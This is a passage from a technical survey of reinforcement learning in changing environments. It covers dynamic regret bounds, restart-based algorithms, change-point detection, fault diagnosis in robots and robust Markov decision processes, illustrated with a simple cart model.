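A more serious limitation is that δ doesn't measure how far apart the next states are. If the cart's motor gain falls from 1 to 0.999, the next velocity is certain to differ slightly, so δ is 1 and the bound doesn't rule out losing the entire return. A measure of distance works better here. If the value changes by at most K per unit of distance between states, and the change in the dynamics moves the next state by at most d, the same derivation gives D ≤ γKd/(1 − γ). This bound has one fewer factor of the horizon, but K may itself grow with the horizon, because a small displacement can affect the reward for a long time.

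### What the old policy loses and what a new one could save

Suppose the agent also has a second action in the rewarding state, which gives a reward of only 0.8 but never makes it leave. Always taking this action is worth 80, so at q = 1 the agent should ignore it and keep the 100 it gets from its old policy. When q falls to 0.99, the old policy's value drops by 49.7 to 50.3, but the best achievable value drops only to 80. The agent could therefore avoid 29.7 of the loss by switching to the second action. Without that action, it couldn't avoid any of the loss.

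A change can also create a gap between the old policy and the best one without reducing the old policy's reward. Suppose a third action gives a reward of 2 but has always ended all further reward, and a change in the dynamics makes it safe. Its value is now 200. The old policy still gets 100, and the agent won't discover the improvement unless it tries the action that used to end all further reward.

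Lobel and Parr show that a policy that was optimal for the old dynamics falls short of the new optimum by at most twice their bound. This is because the change shifts the values of the old and new optimal policies by at most the bound each, and the old policy was at least as good as the new one before the change. In the example, twice the bound is 99.5, while the actual gap is 29.7.

An agent can also lose reward before it notices the change. With q = 0.99, it has a 37 percent chance of staying in the state for 100 steps in a row and a 5 percent chance of staying for 300. It may therefore need several hundred steps of experience to notice a change that has halved the value, and it may be using the wrong action all that time.

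### Dynamic regret and the variation budget

*Model-Free Non-Stationary RL* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses dynamic regret to measure avoidable losses. An agent plays M episodes of H steps each, or T = MH steps in total. Its dynamic regret is the sum, over all episodes, of the value of the best policy for that episode's dynamics minus the value of the policy the agent used. The older static regret compares the agent with the single policy that would have been best over all episodes, which is a poor standard if no single policy is good throughout.

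The variation budget Δ limits the total change. For each step of the episode, Mao and colleagues take the state-action pair whose next-state probabilities change most from one episode to the next, and add up the absolute changes. They sum this over all steps and episodes and do the same for the rewards. If q falls once from 1 to 0.99 in a task with 100-step episodes, this adds 0.02 × 100 = 2 to the total. Differences between steps of the same episode don't count, so a motor that weakens at step 50 of every episode adds nothing. For continuous control, *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (2026) measures the change in the function that produces the next state, which avoids the problem with the cart's slightly weaker motor.

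With S states and A actions, Mao and colleagues prove that every algorithm has a dynamic regret of at least the order of

S^(1/3) · A^(1/3) · Δ^(1/3) · H^(2/3) · T^(2/3)

in some environment. The regret of their own algorithm, RestartQ-UCB, exceeds this by at most a factor of H^(1/3), apart from constants and logarithms.

To derive the exponents of Δ and T, we ignore S, A and H and divide the T steps into L stretches. At the start of each stretch, the environment becomes a new problem in which one action is slightly better than the others, and nothing learned before helps to find it. Finding that action incurs regret of about √(T/L) per stretch, or √(LT) in total. For the action to stay hidden that long, its advantage can only be about √(L/T), so the L changes add up to about L·√(L/T). Setting this sum equal to the budget Δ gives L = Δ^(2/3) · T^(1/3), and the regret √(LT) becomes Δ^(1/3)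 · T^(2/3).

The regret per step is then the cube root of Δ/T, the average rate of change. It is about 0.1 at a rate of one in a thousand and about 0.01 at one in a million, so drift that is a thousand times slower reduces the regret per step only tenfold. If the drift never slows down, the regret per step never goes to zero. *Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) proves the same for linear MDPs, whose rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of known features.

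Changes in the dynamics again matter more than changes in the rewards when the agent has to reach a goal at the lowest cost. The lower bound in *Near-Optimal Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (Chen and Luo, 2022) contains the sum Δ_c + B²Δ_P under a cube root, where Δ_c is the total change in costs, Δ_P is the total change in transition probabilities, and B is the highest expected cost of reaching the goal under the best policy. If B = 100, a change in the transitions counts ten thousand times as much in this sum as a change of the same size in the costs. Chen and Luo found the square surprising, because the optimal value changes by only one factor of B. Their algorithm therefore discards its cost estimates and its transition estimates on separate schedules.

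### Restarts and sliding windows

RestartQ-UCB keeps a table that estimates how much reward each action will lead to from each state. It starts every entry at the highest possible value and always chooses the action with the highest entry. Experience lowers the entries, so the agent keeps trying an action until it has evidence against it. After a fixed number of episodes, it erases the table and starts again. Without the restarts, an agent that has tried an action many times could keep choosing it and rarely test whether another has become better.

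The restart period W has to balance two sources of regret. Learning from scratch every W steps adds about T/√W in total, while using outdated data adds about ΔW. The two are equal when W = (T/Δ)^(2/3), and the regret then has the same exponents as the lower bound. Over a million steps, this means restarting every 10,000 steps if Δ = 1 and every 100 steps if Δ = 1,000.

A sliding-window learner estimates the dynamics only from the last W steps, so it continuously forgets older data. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu found in 2020 that in a changing environment these estimates can still make a transition look very unlikely when it isn't, as Mao and colleagues recount. They addressed this by having the learner treat a wider range of dynamics as plausible, and their regret bound grows as Δ^(1/4) · T^(3/4).

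Any fixed schedule is suboptimal if the environment changes abruptly and rarely. Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, point out that fixed restarts, fixed windows and fixed discounting of old data all lead to bounds of order L^(1/3) · T^(2/3) at best, where L is now the number of stretches between changes. The optimum is √(LT). For a million steps and ten stretches, ignoring constants, the fixed methods' bound is about 21,500 and the optimum is about 3,200.

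Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, measured this waste in two small test environments. RestartQ-UCB often restarted when its policy was still earning the maximum reward. They made it restart only when its recent reward suggested that relearning would be worthwhile, and raise its estimates only as far as the variation budget required. This reduced dynamic regret by 74 percent in a randomly generated environment and by 45 percent in a harder one with abrupt changes. A third method, which adjusts only some of the entries and builds on a different learning algorithm, reduced it by 91 percent in the harder environment, though its regret began to build up again after thousands of episodes. Nonaka and colleagues acknowledge that the reward-based trigger can't detect a change that doesn't affect the agent's reward,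 as when the dangerous action became safe.

### When the amount of change is unknown

The best restart period depends on Δ, which an agent rarely knows in advance. Mao and colleagues therefore propose a second algorithm, Double-Restart Q-UCB, which tries out different restart periods and increasingly uses those that have earned the most reward. Trying out periods adds a term of order T^(3/4) to the regret. The table leaves out the dependence on states, actions, features and episode length.

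| Algorithm | Growth of the regret bound | What it must know about the change |
|---|---|---|
| RestartQ-UCB (Mao and colleagues) | Δ^(1/3) · T^(2/3) | Δ |
| Double-Restart Q-UCB (Mao and colleagues) | Δ^(1/3) · T^(2/3) + T^(3/4) | nothing |
| LSVI-UCB-Restart, for linear MDPs (Zhou and colleagues) | Δ^(1/3) · T^(2/3) | Δ and the change within each restart period |
| The same algorithm with less information | Δ^(1/4) · T^(3/4) | Δ |
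| MASTER, for episodic tasks (Wei and Luo) | the smaller of √(LT) and Δ^(1/3) · T^(2/3) + √T | nothing |

MASTER achieves the best possible exponents without any prior information about the change. It schedules copies of an ordinary learning algorithm over periods of many different lengths and always follows the copy with the shortest current period. Two statistical tests compare the rewards with the copies' predictions, and if either test fails, MASTER restarts from scratch. In tasks that never reset, it needs extra information to do as well, such as how long it can take to get from one state to another.

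These guarantees only take effect after an enormous number of steps. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, included the constants that the formulas usually omit. They proved that MASTER's tests can't trigger a restart unless the run lasts at least 1.24 billion steps. Up to about 4 × 10¹⁴ steps, its regret bound is higher than T, the largest regret any agent could have. In their simulations of bandit problems, which have only one state, algorithms that restarted when a standard test detected an abrupt change consistently did better than MASTER.

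*DARLING* (2026) applies the same detect-and-restart approach to full MDPs that change abruptly. It does not need the number of changes in advance, and its regret is nearly optimal for that setting.

Not knowing the budget still hurts performance when rewards contain little noise. Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, shows that without noise, no single algorithm can match, for every budget, what an algorithm told the budget can achieve. Low noise makes each option quick to evaluate, but the agent still has to keep checking options that may have improved since it last tried them.

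### Recomputing the values after a known change

Even an agent that knows exactly what changed has to work out the new values. In *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning*, Papadimitriou and Peng (2023) studied the smallest possible change to the dynamics, in which some probability at one state-action pair moves from one next state to another. They proved that keeping even a rough estimate of the optimal value up to date can take time nearly proportional to S × A × H per change, averaged over a long sequence of such changes. An algorithm whose average time per change grew only like (SAH)^0.99 could not reliably tell whether the optimal value reaches H/4 at some point or stays below H/100 throughout.

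The proof assumes the strong exponential time hypothesis, which is widely accepted but unproven. The hypothesis is about how quickly an algorithm can find true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most k variables. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. If the hypothesis is true, then for any fixed percentage reduction in the exponent, such as from n to 0.99n, there is a k for which no algorithm is that fast.

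Earlier work considered n sets B and n sets C, all drawn from a small pool of m elements, where either some C lies entirely inside some B or every C shares only a tiny fraction of its elements with any B. It showed that, if the hypothesis holds, telling these two cases apart takes about n² steps, roughly as long as comparing every pair.

Papadimitriou and Peng turn this comparison into a changing MDP. The agent chooses one of the sets B, and the environment moves it to a random element of that set. If the element belongs to the current C, the agent collects reward for the second half of the episode. Otherwise it moves on without reward. The optimal value is high if some B contains all of the current C. Switching to the next C takes at most 2m small changes, which redirect the transitions of individual elements. After about 2mn changes, the optimal values determine the answer for all n² pairs.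 Since m is tiny compared with n, an algorithm that needed much less than n steps per change would solve the problem in much less than n² steps, contradicting the hypothesis. Each B needs its own combination of state, action and step, and the MDP has room for almost SAH such sets.

If B is L times as large as C, a random element of B lands in C with probability only 1/L, even when C lies entirely inside B. The MDP therefore gives the agent L tries in a row, which raises the chance of at least one success to more than 63 percent.

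Adding a new action is easier to handle than changing existing transitions. Papadimitriou and Peng give an algorithm that keeps the value accurate to within ε in an average time of about H⁵/ε³ per new action, however many states there are. A new action can never lower a state's value. The algorithm passes an increase on to earlier states only when it exceeds ε/(4H), and since no value can exceed H, this happens at most 4H²/ε times per state. When existing transitions change, values can go up and down indefinitely, so no such limit applies. In practice, though, adding an action doesn't always take less time. With H = 100 and ε = 1, H⁵/ε³ is ten billion, while SAH for a million states and ten actions is one billion.

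Papadimitriou and Peng think their hardness result suggests that restarting may be better than repairing an old solution, but they also stress that a worst-case result never settles the question in deep learning. Their proof needs a specially built MDP and an adversary who chooses the changes. It also treats the dynamics as a table, and they leave open what happens when a neural network or another function represents the values. Real changes often have much more structure than those in the proof. For example, a worn motor alters the cart's transitions in every state where the command isn't zero. In a table, that would change a huge number of entries, but a single number, the gain, describes all of the changes. An engineer could compute good policies for several gains in advance and choose among them once the gain is known.

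## Why is it hard to model how an environment changes?

An engineer who has prepared a policy for each possible motor gain still has to work out that the gain is what changed and estimate its current value. An explicit change model would help, but it has to specify which quantities vary, how they evolve, when they switch, and how they enter the equations for the next state. In a model of the cart, for example, only the gain g might vary. Wear would lower it by 0.001 per step, a slipping belt would halve it about once in 10,000 steps, and g would multiply the command in the velocity equation.

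In a simulator, the designer decides how the environment changes. *Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026), a study of how agents can forget outdated value estimates, uses the NS-Gym toolkit to change chosen parameters by small increments at random steps. It limits these changes so that gravity, for example, never reaches zero.

Nobody knows in advance exactly how a real machine will change. Lists of what can vary come mostly from past failures, so they leave out whatever hasn't failed yet. Wear depends on load, temperature and maintenance, so two identical motors can age very differently, and belts can slip without warning. Even an engineer who knows the physical cause of a change has to work out which terms in the equations it affects. For example, doubling the cart's mass halves the gain, but it also raises the drag factor from 0.9 to 0.95, because the same drag force now slows twice the mass.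 *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Dynamically Varying Environments* (2020) noted that several methods assumed a known pattern of change, and that such changes are often hard to track in practice.

### Different changes, same data

Two carts with different drag and gain can look identical under a braking policy, but a few other commands would tell them apart. Some ambiguities remain whatever the machine does. Engineers describe each link of a robot arm by its mass, its center of mass and its resistance to rotation. As *Reproducible Dynamic Parameter Identification for a Low-Cost Robot Arm* (2026) explains, the arm's motion reveals only certain linear combinations of these numbers, and the arm's geometry determines which ones. *A Geometric Characterization of Observability in Inertial Parameter Identification* (2017) interprets the undetectable changes as transfers of inertia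 across the joints, from one link to another. *Trajectory Synthesis for Fisher Information Maximization* (2017) gives the example of a frictionless two-link pendulum on a cart, where many pairs of link masses fit the motion equally well and no trajectory can distinguish them.

If two changes have the same effect under every possible command, a controller can treat them alike. Knowing which one occurred still matters for repairs, and for forecasts, since the two may develop differently. It matters more when the changes look alike only under the current commands, because the next task may require different ones.

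When the world model is imperfect, its own errors are another possible explanation for the data. Suppose the agent's model has learned a motor gain of 0.9 when the true gain is 1. Under full command, its velocity predictions are off by 0.1 at every step. If the motor then wears until its gain is 0.9, the error disappears, and an agent that watches for rising errors misses the change.

*How Uncertain Is My Action?* (Li, Yang et al., 2026) proves a general version of this for planners whose world model stays fixed after training. The total prediction error combines the effect of a fault with the model's own error, and a weaker motor can reduce the total because the robot moves less. For the weakest faults tested, the total error ranked a faulty stretch above a healthy one 44 to 60 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent that guessing gives.

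To fix this, they compute how each suspected fault would move the prediction and keep only the part of the error that points in those directions. This works much better, but faults that move the prediction in nearly the same direction, such as a rotation and a shear of the commanded movements, remain hard to separate. A model error that stays constant throughout a recording session also looks just like a fault. Li and colleagues prove that no amount of data from one session can reveal a fault smaller than the usual variation between sessions, unless the session includes a reference recording of the healthy machine.

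### Delay and false alarms

A change can't show up in the data before it happens, and the first signs of it look like noise. The classic way to handle this is the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which dates from 1954. Suppose random gusts disturb the cart's velocity at each step with a standard deviation of 0.2. Let z be the predicted velocity minus the observed one, divided by 0.2. The test keeps a running score S, which starts at zero, and updates it at each step:

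S ← max(0, S + z − k)

The detector raises an alarm when the score S exceeds a threshold h. With a healthy motor, z averages zero, and subtracting k keeps bringing S back down. If the gain falls from 1 to 0.8, z averages 1 under full command and 0.5 under half command. The table uses k = 0.5 and average run lengths published by the statistics-software company SAS.

| Threshold h | Steps between false alarms | Delay at full command | Delay at half command |
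|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 335 | 8.4 | 26.7 |
| 5 | 931 | 10.4 | 38.0 |
| 6 | 2,553 | 12.4 | 51.3 |

If the fault begins as the cart starts from rest at full command, the cart is on average about 4.6 units behind after 8 steps and 9.7 after 12, so waiting for stronger evidence roughly doubles the distance lost.

Raising h from 4 to 6 makes false alarms 7.6 times rarer and adds 4 steps of delay. This is close to the general rule in *Sequential change-point detection* (2022). For a threshold b on the accumulated evidence, the time between false alarms grows like e^b, while the delay grows only like b/D, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the distribution of the data after the change differs from the one before. For a shift of one standard deviation in normally distributed data, D is 0.5, so raising the threshold by 2 should multiply the time between false alarms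 by 7.4 and add 4 steps of delay. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) reviews a lower bound showing that no other test can do better to first order when false alarms must be very rare.

This trade-off works well when the fault is large compared with the noise. At 50 steps per second, a threshold of h = 4 gives a false alarm every 7 seconds. By the same rule, one false alarm per day needs a threshold of about 13.4 and a delay of about 27 steps, or half a second. But D is proportional to the square of the shift, so at a tenth of full command, evidence builds up a hundred times more slowly.

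*Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured the same trade-off in teams of learning agents. With more sensitive settings, the detector found the change earlier but raised many more false alarms before it and repeated alarms after it. When the reward function changed, the detection delay also varied widely between training runs.

Some tests are so conservative that they never trigger in practice. The minimum of 1.24 billion steps for MASTER, the algorithm by Wei and Luo, is optimistic. *DARLING* calculates that in tabular MDPs, MASTER's tests can't trigger before about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ episodes. The paper also reports an error in the proof of MASTER's regret bound. The proof conditions on an event that alters the random schedule of the algorithm's copies, but still uses the original probabilities. The paper finds no way to repair this, so the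 bound lacks a valid proof.

### Detecting a change and forgetting old data

A detector needs a baseline for normal error. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) uses a simple threshold, which was enough because a fully trained world model's errors stay nearly constant. If the agent is still learning, its errors change even in a stable environment.

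*Changepoint-Aware World Models* (Yang, 2026) deals with this by comparing each error with recent ones. The agent is DreamerV3, which learns a world model and trains its policy inside it. A CUSUM test monitors the model's dynamics-prediction loss every 100 frames, standardizing it by the mean and spread of 100 earlier readings. As the model gradually learns, this baseline shifts along with the errors, so only abrupt changes raise an alarm. Slow wear would presumably shift the baseline too, but Yang did not test gradual changes.

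After an alarm, the agent cuts its stored experience from about 150,000 transitions to the latest 10,000 but keeps its networks. The old transitions would otherwise keep training the model on outdated dynamics. Yang compared this with two alternatives that keep all the data, one of which also resets the part of the model that predicts the dynamics. All three versions started from the same trained agent, a simulated two-legged walker, and the table shows their average return over three random seeds.

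| Change | Frames since the change | Keep everything | Reset the dynamics model | Discard old data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity doubled | 0–30,000 | 268 | 171 | 323 |
| Gravity doubled | 30,000–90,000 | 256 | 441 | 459 |
| Motor gain halved | 0–30,000 | 172 | 183 | 278 |
| Motor gain halved | 30,000–90,000 | 173 | 440 | 467 |

Discarding data did better than resetting the model on every seed in the first 30,000 frames, but later the two were about equal. In the second window, even the best version averaged only about half the return from before the change, which was about 900, though doubled gravity may also lower the best return the walker can reach.

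In these comparisons, the experimenter triggered the response at the true moment of the change. When the detector triggered it instead, in the gravity experiment, it did so 200 to 1,000 frames after the change, with no earlier false alarm, and the benefit remained. That delay is short compared with the tens of thousands of frames that recovery took.

Forgetting can also hurt performance. When gravity rose by only 50%, the agent that kept all its data recovered to about 900 by itself, while the one that discarded its data leveled off at about 716. Much of the old experience was still useful, so an agent needs some idea of how large the change is before it decides what to forget. All these results come from one task and one pre-trained agent, so it is unclear how well they carry over to other robots.

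### Why past drift may not predict future drift

An agent that could forecast a change wouldn't have to wait for evidence that it had happened. *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* forecasts shifting offsets in an agent's sensor readings. A pre-trained time-series model predicts the offsets from earlier ones, and a second model corrects the prediction using the agent's observations. The combination improved performance even when the offset changed every 50 steps within an episode. The method needs the true past offsets, which became available after each episode, and those offsets must contain a pattern.

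The same past data can be consistent with several different futures. Suppose the cart's gain has fallen from 1 to 0.9 over the last 100 steps. If the cause is steady wear, the gain will be 0.8 after another 100. If the motor was only warming up, the gain may stay at 0.9. If a technician is about to replace the belt, it will return to 1.

Random variation makes even a real trend hard to use. Suppose the gain falls by 0.001 per step on average, but each step also adds a lasting random change with a standard deviation of 0.01. Over 100 steps, the trend and the accumulated randomness are each about 0.1, so the uncertainty in an estimate of the trend is as large as the trend itself. After 1,000 steps the uncertainty is still a third of the trend, and by then the average motor has stopped working. *Black-Mamba* (2026) states that forecasting makes sense only if the predictable part of the drift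 exceeds the noise over the period that matters for the task.

Some methods treat the past as switching among a few recurring conditions. This suits patterns like rush-hour traffic, but *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* (2025) points out that such methods can't represent a condition that has never occurred. Acting on a forecast can also make it wrong. An agent that predicts wear in a motor may push the motor less, so it wears more slowly than predicted.

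Assumptions about drift matter even for an agent that estimates only the current dynamics. Li and colleagues compared two estimators of a robot's gain as it decayed. Pooling all past data as if the gain were constant raised task success by 12.0 percentage points over doing nothing, while allowing the gain to drift raised it by 26.6 points. When the gain was constant, the two estimators did about equally well.

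### Faults that the policy never exercises

Suppose the cart has a spare motor with command c and gain g₂, which gives v' = 0.9v + a + g₂·c. The current policy always sets c = 0, so if the spare motor fails, the cart will move exactly as before until a later task needs both motors.

Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, call this dormant drift. A change is dormant under a policy if the policy's trajectories have the same probability distribution with and without the fault. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the transition probabilities at the states and actions along the way. A fault changes the transition probabilities at only some states and actions, so if the policy never reaches them, every factor stays the same. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions is then zero, and no test on this data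 can detect the fault, however sensitive or long the test is. To detect it, the agent has to do something it would not otherwise do.

*DARLING* presents a general method for detecting changes in MDPs with a limited number of states. Good learners rarely choose actions that seem inferior, so they can miss changes in what those actions do. The algorithm therefore occasionally runs an episode of purely random actions and uses the results only to look for changes. It tests the reward and the probability of each next state separately for every combination of state, action and step. With 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, that makes 8,800 tests. The method also relies on random actions reaching the changed state often enough, and random actions are usually undesirable on a real robot.

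Nguyen and Huynh instead use a library of short test movements, each exercising one mechanism. Their agent knows the healthy dynamics and can run a limited number of tests to prepare for a task it has not yet seen. For each test, a model predicts how a healthy machine would respond and how a machine with a reference fault would respond. The reference fault is usually a mechanism working at 35 percent of its normal strength. The difference between the two predictions is the fault's signature. The agent measures how far the real response deviates from the healthy prediction in the direction of this signature.

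For the spare motor, a test with c = 1 from rest should give a velocity of 1 if the motor is healthy and 0.35 under the reference fault, so the signature is −0.65. If the observed velocity is 0.6, the deviation is −0.4, or 62 percent of the signature, which means the motor is at 60 percent strength. On a robot, the response is a trajectory of many variables, and comparing it with the signature removes noise in all other directions.

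The method, Evidence-Gated Matched-Pulse Transport (EG-MPT), estimates the location and severity of the fault separately. It sorts the match into a few categories and uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that each mechanism is faulty. It then picks the next test by its expected reduction in risk for future tasks, relative to its cost. The exact size of the match affects only the severity estimate, and only if the category is more likely with a fault than without one. A poor severity model therefore can't misdirect the search for the location.

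After a few more tests, the agent strengthens its commands to compensate. If it thinks a motor is equally likely to be at full strength or at 60 percent, it multiplies the command by 1.18, which minimizes the expected squared difference between the intended and actual output. It then computes a cautious lower estimate of its return on each possible task, and switches to a fallback policy where that estimate is too low.

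All this assumes that at most one mechanism has changed. For a robot with twelve joints, that leaves 13 possibilities, compared with 4,096 if any set of joints may be faulty. The assumption fails on a cold night that weakens every joint at once.

Nguyen and Huynh compared the method with seven other ways of choosing tests on six simulated robots. The table shows the percentage of faults detected.

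| Robot | Random tests | Best competing method | EG-MPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 8.5 | 32.5 | 55.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 8.5 | 33.5 | 75.0 |
| Hopper | 88.0 | 98.5 | 98.5 |
| Humanoid | 3.5 | 24.0 | 16.5 |
| Swimmer | 99.0 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| Walker2d | 30.5 | 77.0 | 73.5 |

On the humanoid, every method missed at least three quarters of the faults, so deliberate testing is necessary here but far from sufficient. EG-MPT has a clearer advantage in judging how severe a fault is. Across four of the robots, its average error in estimating the remaining strength was 0.15, against 0.23 for the next best method, and it raised its first alert after 14.9 rounds instead of 17.0. In about 15 percent of cases, the return still fell below the estimate that was meant to be cautious.

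The advantage disappeared for mild faults because the response was hardly larger than the noise. In a simulated battery pack, the response was not proportional to the fault, and the method assigned more confidence to a wrong estimate of the fault's severity. On a simulated power grid, the correction sometimes required faster changes than the generators could deliver.

### Where explicit change models work

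These obstacles are smaller when engineers know the possible faults in advance. Li and colleagues assume that a fault rotates, stretches or shears the robot's commands in an unknown way, which leaves only four numbers to estimate for movements in a plane. In a simulated pushing task, such faults reduced the success rate from 87.3 to 65.0 percent. Estimating the four numbers and using them to cancel the fault restored it to 86.2 percent, and a planner given the true fault at the same point did about as well. A more flexible correction that didn't assume the form of the fault reached only 77.8 percent, and none of the five methods that retrained parts of the model exceeded 67.3 percent.

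These estimates pooled data from 50 episodes with the same fault, which a single robot would take a while to collect. The method also worked on a real arm whose base joint was 10 degrees off. The camera detected the offset, which the joint sensors had missed, and the correction reduced the reaching error from 36–38 millimeters to 3.0–5.5. In a harder simulated task, correcting from the start instead of waiting for an alarm lowered the success rate by 7.5 percentage points when there was no fault, because the estimator treated noise as a fault.

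Known physics can provide the part of the model that describes how a change affects the dynamics. *Physics-Informed Causal Reasoning for Nonstationary Robot Dynamics* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies a simulated robot arm carrying an unknown load. In classical mechanics, the arm's inertia and potential energy determine its equations of motion. A network therefore infers four numbers from the last 240 milliseconds of motion and uses them to adjust only these two quantities. The model then calculates the gravity and velocity-dependent forces from the inertia and potential energy, so a heavier load changes all of them consistently.

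The network was trained on loads of up to 2 kilograms and tested while the load grew from 0.1 to 4 kilograms. Over 300 milliseconds, its predictions of the carried cube's position were off by an average of 4.9 centimeters for loads in the training range and 6.8 centimeters for heavier ones, compared with 6.1 and 11.2 centimeters for the best competing methods. When the load jumped from 0.1 to 2 kilograms, the model's gravity and inertia terms for the shoulder joint covered 90 percent of the change within 200 milliseconds.

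It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the physics. A competing model with the same kind of equations had an error of 21.4 centimeters on the heavier loads, worse than two models without physics. But it had fewer than 7,000 parameters, against 6.5 million for the new network, and it ran without the ready-made robot model it was designed to use. The new network also used the true loads during training to organize its four numbers. Since the cube is only 4.8 centimeters wide, an error of 6.8 centimeters would still be a problem for precise work.

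The first and last obstacles appear here too. The four numbers reflected the load's mass but did not visibly reflect its center of mass, which affects the joint torques only about a twentieth as much. Before the arm lifted the load, the estimates for different masses largely overlapped, because the weight was not yet acting on the arm. The model also does not forecast the load. It holds its estimate fixed during each prediction and updates it only when new observations arrive. Lee and colleagues tested these predictions only in simulation and have not yet used them to control the arm.

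## Can a policy be robust without identifying the change?

An agent that can't tell what has changed can still choose a policy that does reasonably well under every change it might face. A robust Markov decision process replaces the transition dynamics P with an uncertainty set 𝒫, which contains all the dynamics that the designer considers possible. The agent then solves

max_π min_{P ∈ 𝒫} R(π, P)

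where R(π, P) is the expected return of policy π under dynamics P. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describes this as a game in which the agent commits to a policy and an adversary then picks the worst dynamics for it.

In the earlier example with γ = 0.99, the risky action gives reward 1 and keeps the agent in the rewarding state with probability q. It is worth 100 normally and 50.3 when a fault lowers q to 0.99. The safe action gives reward 0.8 and is worth 80 either way. If 𝒫 includes the fault, the max-min choice is the safe action, which gives up 20 if nothing goes wrong and gains 29.7 if the fault occurs. If q could never fall below 0.998, the risky action would be worth at least 83, and the agent should take it.

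A policy can sometimes be made more robust without performing worse in the original environment. When the cart's policy pushed it back toward its target with a = −0.08p, the loop became unstable once the motor gain exceeded 1.25. Halving the factor to 0.04 raises that limit to 2.5. With the healthy motor, the smaller factor also makes the swings halve every 22 steps instead of every 69.

The guarantee covers only the dynamics in the set. Grand-Clément describes a common way to build this set, by estimating the transition probabilities from data and adding a margin of error that is wider where there are fewer observations. These margins cover estimation errors but not later changes in the dynamics. A year of data from a healthy motor gives a narrow set that leaves out the worn motor. Planning for the wrong fault can also be worse than planning for none. If the safe action is the one that develops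 the fault, it is worth only 40.2, while an agent that ignored robustness would still earn 100 from the risky one.

### The robust Bellman equation and rectangularity

If the adversary can choose the dynamics separately for every state and action, the worst case satisfies a Bellman equation with an extra minimum:

V(s) = maxₐ min_{P ∈ 𝒫(s, a)} ( r(s, a) + γ · Σₛ′ P(s') · V(s') )

Here 𝒫(s, a) is the set of possible next-state distributions for that state and action. In the example, V = 80 solves the equation, because the safe action gives 0.8 + 0.99 × 80 = 80 and the risky one gives at worst 1 + 0.99 × 0.99 × 80 = 79.4. An algorithm can find the solution by starting from any guess and applying the right-hand side repeatedly, since each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

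This independence is called the rectangularity assumption. Grand-Clément and Si (2024), in *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, write that researchers first proved the method correct for sets that are independent across state-action pairs, and later required independence only across states. Under this weaker assumption, the dynamics of different actions in the same state may depend on each other, and the best policy may have to randomize. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, with two states and two actions, the best policy takes one action with probability √3 − 1, or about 73 percent.

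Without rectangularity, even finding the worst case for a fixed policy can be NP-hard, which means that no one knows an efficient general algorithm. Grand-Clément shows this with a proof adapted from Joel Goh and coauthors. The proof starts from the classic NP-hard problem of deciding whether some round trip along a network's links visits each of its N nodes exactly once. The nodes become states, with a reward of 1 at the starting node and 0 elsewhere, and the agent has no choices. The adversary sets the transition probabilities along the links, but the probabilities into each state, like those out of it, must add up to 1. This ties the states together and limits the average time to return to the start to at most N steps. The adversary therefore can't push the expected discounted reward below 1/(1 − γ^N), and it reaches this minimum only if every trip back to the start takes exactly N steps.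 That is possible only if the network has a round trip of the required kind, so computing the worst case would reveal whether one exists.

*Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that uncertainties in many practical problems are correlated across states, and that the usual shrinking-error argument then can't be used. Ignoring the correlations makes the problem tractable, but it also makes the assumed worst case worse than anything that could happen.

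Suppose the cart's motor gain is between 0.5 and 1. The cart starts from rest, pushes at full command for five steps and then brakes until it stops. It travels 17.5 units with a gain of 1 throughout, and 8.8 with a gain of 0.5. A rectangular set lets the gain differ from state to state, so the adversary can give the cart a strong motor while it accelerates and a weak one while it brakes. The cart then travels 21.7 units, so a robust planner would leave 4.1 more units in front of a wall than any constant gain requires. The extra distance is justified if the belt slips only under braking, but unnecessary for ordinary wear. Grand-Clément also covers compromises between the two extremes, such as sets that limit how many states can deviate from their normal dynamics.

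### What a worst-case policy gives up by not learning

An agent repeatedly chooses between two doors. One leads to a reward of 1 and the other to nothing, and both then lead back to the start. The agent doesn't know which door is which. This example simplifies one of Grand-Clément's. The best policy that ignores the past flips a coin every time, and with γ = 0.99 its expected discounted reward is 24.9. An agent that picks its first door at random, sees whether it gets the reward, and then always uses the better door gets 49.3, nearly the 49.7 it would get if it had known the better door from the beginning.

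This advantage disappears in the worst case if the adversary can swap the doors again before every visit. Grand-Clément proves that when dynamics can change at every step, independently in each state, some policy that always acts the same way in the same state is optimal by the max-min standard. Past observations can't improve the guarantee, because the adversary can make them useless. This simplifies the robust problem, but in a slowly changing environment such a policy ignores most of what the agent could know, and policies that use memory to adapt can do much better.

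Limiting how fast the dynamics can change is one way to recover some of this. Lecarpentier and Rachelson assume that the agent knows the current dynamics at each decision but not how they will develop. If the dynamics change by at most L per step, then n steps ahead they lie within L·n of the current ones. If the cart's gain is now 1 and L = 0.001, its gain in 50 steps will be between 0.95 and 1.05. The uncertainty set is therefore small for the near future, where most of the discounted reward lies, and grows further ahead.

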